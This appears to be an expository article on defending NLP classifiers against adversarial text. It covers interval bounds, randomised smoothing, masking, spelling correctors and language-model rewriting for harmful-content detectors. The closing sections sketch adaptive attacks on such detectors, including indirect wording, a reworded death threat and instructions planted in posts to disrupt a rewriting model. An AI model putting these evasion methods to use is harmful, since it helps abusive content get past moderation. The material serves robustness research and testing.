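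Jia and colleagues' boxes allow every word to change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to a few replacements and uses a tighter shape, called a simplex, instead of the box. The method passes each version with a single replacement through the first layer and takes the lowest and highest results. In the soup example, this gives a lowest score of 0.1, which certifies the review.

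To cover up to δ replacements, Huang and colleagues multiply the effect of each single replacement by δ. Suppose the worst replacement for one word in a ten-word review lowers the score by 0.2, and the worst for each of the other nine words lowers it by 0.1. Three replacements can then lower the score by at most 0.4. The resulting simplex allows for a drop of 0.6, while a box that lets all ten words change allows for 1.1. After the first layer, Huang and colleagues use ordinary intervals.

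The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions if an attacker can introduce up to three typos, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. An attack tests some of these versions, and an exhaustive check tests them all. A certificate uses bounds on the model's output to prove that no version changes the prediction, without testing them individually. Certified accuracy therefore can't exceed accuracy under the exhaustive check. If it is lower, the bounds are too loose to certify some sentences that the model classifies correctly in every version.

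Huang and colleagues report that training on the bounds greatly raised certified accuracy on SST and AG News while keeping nearly the same accuracy on unchanged text. They used a shallow CNN because it is easier to verify, and they say that scaling such methods to large models is an open challenge.

### Bounds that widen with every layer

Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but the method subtracts the range from itself and gives −2 to 2. Every layer of a deep network combines values that depend on the same words, so this error builds up.

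Attention adds to the problem because it gives each word a share of influence that must add up to 1 across the text, while the interval method bounds each share separately. Suppose a text has two words whose attention scores can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. A word's share is largest when its own score is 1 and the other word's is 0, which gives e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. The interval method allows both words this share at once, for a total of 1.46.

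*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. If each layer doubled their width, for example, the 12 layers of the smaller standard BERT would make them 4,096 times as wide. A range that wide would nearly always include both labels, even if no replacement changed the prediction.

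Some later methods keep track of the connections. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes several that use zonotopes, shapes that record which quantities vary together, so that x − x comes out as zero. Cert-RNN applies zonotopes to LSTMs. DeepT applies them to transformers, the family that includes BERT, and certifies regions 28 times as large as earlier methods could. Goyal and colleagues still conclude that researchers have tried certified methods on only a few tasks and on smaller networks.

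Developers can also avoid the problem of depth by removing the differences between synonyms before the first layer. The Synonym Encoding Method, which the survey also covers, gives every word in a cluster of synonyms the same code. If "good", "decent" and "fine" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the output, however deep the network is. Robust Encodings does the same for misspellings.

Deciding where a cluster ends is difficult. "Superb", "good", "decent" and "tolerable" are each close in meaning to the next, but giving all four the same code would hide the difference between enthusiasm and faint praise. Smaller clusters preserve that difference, but the guarantee then doesn't cover some replacements.

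### Random noise and majority votes

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The developer makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. For images, the alteration is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority label can't change while the attacker's change is smaller than

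R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B is the probability of the next most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.90 and p_B is 0.10. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. This covers changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness level, which gives an L2 distance of 0.22, but not by two levels, which gives 0.43. The usual attack allows changes of up to eight levels per value.

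The proof works because two similar images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies. Gaussian noise can't be added to whole words, so text methods need another source of randomness that makes two similar reviews produce overlapping collections of altered copies.

SAFER, one of the defences in Li and colleagues' comparison, gets this overlap by replacing words with random synonyms. Suppose "good" and "decent" each have five possible replacements, four of them shared. Swapping one word for the other in the original review can then change at most 20% of the votes, so the majority will stay positive if more than 70% of the copies were classified as positive before the swap. Two such swaps can change up to 36% of the votes, which raises the threshold to 86%.

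Longer synonym lists overlap more and give stronger guarantees, but they also include less suitable words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER had to connect many unrelated words, and that its accuracy on unchanged text fell from 96% to 82% while its robustness improved somewhat. Li and colleagues measured 91.5% for SAFER on unchanged IMDb reviews, so the loss depends on the data and settings.

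The method in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* adds noise to the network's internal representation of a text instead of to its words. It certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each. These percentages are high for certified robustness, but the guarantees cover only the word replacements that the paper permits.

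### Hiding most of the review

RanMASK, which Goyal and colleagues also describe, is designed to work without knowing the attacker's synonym list. It makes many copies of a review, masks words at random in each, and has a BERT or RoBERTa classifier label every copy. The majority label becomes the prediction.

If a defence hides 24 words in each copy of a 34-word restaurant review, ten stay visible. An attacker who changes one word affects only the copies where that word is visible, which are 10/34 of the total, or 29.4%. In the worst case, all of these copies switch to the wrong label, and the correct label loses 29.4 percentage points. If the correct label started with more than 79.4% of the copies, it still has more than 50%, so the prediction can't flip.

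If the attacker changes two words, both are hidden in (24/34) × (23/33), or 49.2%, of the copies, and at least one is visible in the other 50.8%. Even if the classifier labels every unaffected copy correctly, those copies can't form a majority, so this simple bound gives no guarantee. The attack may still fail, but there is no proof that it will.

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee. The table shows the majority needed for the same review.

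| Visible words per copy | One changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 5 | 64.7% | 77.6% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Two words give a classifier little information, so the bottom row is less useful than it looks. If "awful" is the only polarity word in the review, it appears in only 5.9% of the copies, and the classifier has to classify the rest from pairs such as "soup" and "Tuesday". Masking therefore suits reviews that express the same opinion several times, which are also the hardest to attack by replacing a single word.

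A related problem is that the bound covers few changes in long reviews. In a 200-word review with 20 visible words per copy, it can cover at most six changed words, or 3% of the text, whereas Li and colleagues let their attackers change 10%.

The developer also has to estimate the majority from a sample, because the 34-word review has about 131 million masked copies. If 820 of 1,000 sampled copies are positive, the true share is above 80% with about 95% confidence, which is just enough to certify the review against one changed word. If 82 of 100 are positive, the same calculation puts the lower bound at only about 76%, which is too low to certify it.

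Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that smoothing treats all words alike, whereas attackers pick the most influential ones. This equal treatment may explain some of the accuracy that smoothed classifiers lose, but the masking proof holds whichever words the attacker picks.

### Changes outside the proof

A certificate covers only a specified set of changes. Jia and colleagues' proof does not cover synonyms outside their sets, and the masking calculation assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding any. Neither covers a trigger phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes" added at the start of a review, or a paraphrase of the whole text.

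Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, extends the guarantee to cover replacing, inserting, deleting and reordering words. It models each operation as a probability distribution from which the developer samples altered texts. This covers more attacks, but the developer still has to specify the type and amount of change in advance, and a spammer who rewrites a message from scratch need not stay within those limits.

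The list can also be too broad. The masking proof holds whatever word replaces the original, including an antonym. If a classifier labels "The soup was good and we enjoyed the evening" positive by a large enough majority, the proof guarantees that the label will stay positive when "awful" replaces "good". That may be correct for a longer review full of praise, but it would be an error for a review whose opinion depends on that one word. Certified accuracy still counts such a review as a success.

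### Image defences that depended on secrecy

Interval bounds and smoothing remain valid when the attacker knows exactly how they work. Many image defences fail under that condition, and their designers often tested them on pictures made to fool the unprotected classifier, with the defence hidden from the attacker.

Meng and Chen's MagNet uses autoencoders trained to reproduce ordinary pictures. If a reproduction differs too much from the input, MagNet rejects the picture. Otherwise it passes the reproduction to the classifier, because reproducing a picture should remove small adversarial changes. Carlini and Wagner broke this defence in 2017 with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They trained their own autoencoders and searched for pictures that still fooled the classifier after passing through them. These pictures also fooled MagNet, and they needed only slightly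 larger changes than they would have without the defence.

Some of the picture transformations in Guo and colleagues' defence can't be usefully differentiated and others include random choices, so ordinary PGD can't get a usable gradient for the original pixels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the transformation as usual to get the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as if the transformation had left the picture unchanged. This works because the transformed picture closely resembles the original. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Their attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

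Researchers still study simple transformations. In 2026, Hummel and colleagues tested rounding each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels on their handwritten-digit classifier. Under PGD with an ε of 0.15, this raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. The gain ranged from 14.1 to 14.6 points over five random starts.

With 16 levels, neighbouring values are 0.067 apart. Rounding therefore removes a change of 0.03 to a black pixel but only reduces a change of 0.15 to 0.13. Hummel and colleagues made the adversarial pictures without the rounding step, so the 46.56% is an upper limit on the defence's real accuracy. An attacker who knew about the rounding would probably do better with the method from *Obfuscated Gradients*. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and warn that such results often fail under stronger tests.

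### Spelling correction, rare words and rewriting

Cleaning seems more promising for text than for images, because some attacks leave obvious traces. A spelling corrector can turn "awfull" back into "awful" before the review reaches the classifier. Goyal and colleagues describe correctors based on a recurrent network that recognises words despite jumbled, missing or extra letters. If the network doesn't recognise a word, the corrector can keep it, replace it with a neutral one, or pass it to a second network trained on more general text.

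A corrector can't repair a replacement that is correctly spelled, so it would leave "The broth was lousy." unchanged. An attacker who knows about the corrector could also choose errors that produce another real word, such as "god" for "good", or errors that it corrects to the wrong word.

Other defences flag rare words or swap them for common ones, because synonym attacks often replace a common word with an unusual one, as when GAversary changed "undone" to "conquered". Chai and colleagues point out that this fails when the attacker uses common synonyms. The attacker only has to remove rare words from the candidate list. This leaves fewer candidates and may lower the success rate, but it also makes the text read better.

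A third kind of detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote, replaces random words with synonyms and flags the input as adversarial if the majority label of the resulting texts differs from the original prediction. This assumes that an adversarial example depends on a few exact words and stops working when they change. Liu and colleagues' SEP-Attack selects texts whose close variants also fool its surrogates. Such texts should be harder for this detector to catch, although SEP-Attack selects them for a different purpose.

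For sentiment models, Goyal and colleagues describe a defence that makes several copies of randomly chosen sentences from a review, replaces or drops words in the copies, corrects their spelling and takes a majority vote. They report that it restored accuracy to its pre-attack level. That would be a strong result if the attacker had searched for examples that fooled the voting system, but a much weaker one if the examples came from attacks on the original classifier.

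A language model can go further than these methods by rewriting the whole text, correcting misspellings, replacing odd synonyms and smoothing out clumsy sentences in one step. But it can only recover an opinion that is still in the text. If an attacker has changed "awful" to "unreal", a faithful rewrite may well turn the complaint into praise.

### Rewriting posts to detect harmful content

Chai and colleagues built a rewriting defence for classifiers that detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. They prompt LLaMA, an open language model, to rewrite a post in several ways while keeping its meaning. The classifier estimates the probability that each version, including the original, is harmful, and the system averages these estimates.

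They tested the defence on BERT with four attacks. DeepWordBug alters characters, TFAdjusted swaps synonyms under strict limits, TREPAT takes its edits from a language model's paraphrases, and ExplainDrive makes several kinds of change to the most influential words. The table shows attack success rates for recognising rumours in posts about news events.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
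|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Masking words and refilling them | 52.4% | 63.5% | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Detecting and restoring changes | 31.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Average over several rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

SAFER gave some protection against synonyms but none against paraphrases, which its random synonyms don't imitate. Masking and refilling, a relative of RanMASK in which BERT fills the gaps, hardly helped. The rewriting methods did much better, and most of their benefit seems to come from the language model. Averaging several rewrites improved three of the four results by a few points, but against paraphrases it did worse than the simpler cleaning method.

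Chai and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for using more rewrites. The probability that the average gives the correct label is at least

1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · δ²)

where N is the number of rewrites, σ² is the variance of the classifier's estimates, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the decision threshold. If σ² is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, nine rewrites give a lower limit of 90%.

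This is much weaker than a certificate. It assumes that the expected estimate is on the correct side of the threshold, but an attacker will look for posts where it isn't. It also assumes that the estimates are independent, but all the rewrites come from the same altered post and may repeat its misleading words. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls from 90% to 45%, and no number of rewrites can raise it above 50%. In smoothing, the developer chooses the noise and so knows its distribution.

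The full system combines five classifiers, learns how much weight to give each prediction, and trains on adversarial examples. The ExplainDrive attack, which Chai and colleagues left out of the training, succeeded against it 13.2% of the time. The rate was 30.7% when BERT was the only classifier and 16.8% without the adversarial training, so using several classifiers made the larger difference. The system needs considerable computation, since using nine rewrites means generating nine texts and running 50 classifications for every post.

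Chai and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the details of the detector. However, the four attacks they test are all existing methods, and none targets the rewriting step. In their experiments, a "new attack" is one that the developer hasn't trained on, not one designed to beat the defence. Most of the detection and correction methods in Goyal and colleagues' survey likewise address standard synonym swaps and misspellings.

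An adaptive attacker could run LLaMA on each candidate post and keep the candidates whose rewrites also fool the classifiers. This applies the averaging method from *Obfuscated Gradients* to text, using scores instead of gradients. The attacker could start with indirect wording, since a rewrite that preserves a post's meaning could easily preserve its indirectness too. Chai and colleagues give the example of a death threat reworded as "I would love to send you to heaven today", which got past a hate-speech detector. The attacker might also add instructions to the post that interfere with the rewriting. Until someone tries such attacks, the success rates in the table are best read as lower limits.

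### Blocked gradients and attacks that don't use them

A spelling corrector or a language model also blocks gradients, since its output is a new sequence of words. Blocking gradients is weak evidence of robustness for text, because every text classifier already converts words to tokens, a step without a useful gradient, and attackers have learned to search around it. For example, Xu and colleagues' defended LSTM resisted HotFlip far better than it resisted TextFooler, which doesn't need gradients.

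Random defences can disrupt a score-based search by making the scores noisy, but the attacker can repeat each query and average the results. Suppose a replacement lowers the correct label's probability by 0.05, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. One query can't reliably detect the drop. Averaging 16 queries reduces the standard deviation to 0.025, which makes the drop fairly easy to detect. The defence therefore multiplies the number of queries by 16, which helps if the service limits queries, but it doesn't make the classifier itself more robust.

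Running TextFooler against the complete system, including the cleaning step, is a better test than replaying old examples. The scores then reflect the cleaning, so the search keeps only the changes that survive it. But TextFooler still chooses its candidates without regard to the defence. A fully adaptive test would also match the candidates to the defence, using common synonyms against a rare-word detector, misspellings that form real words against a spelling corrector, and indirect phrasing against a language model that rewrites the text.
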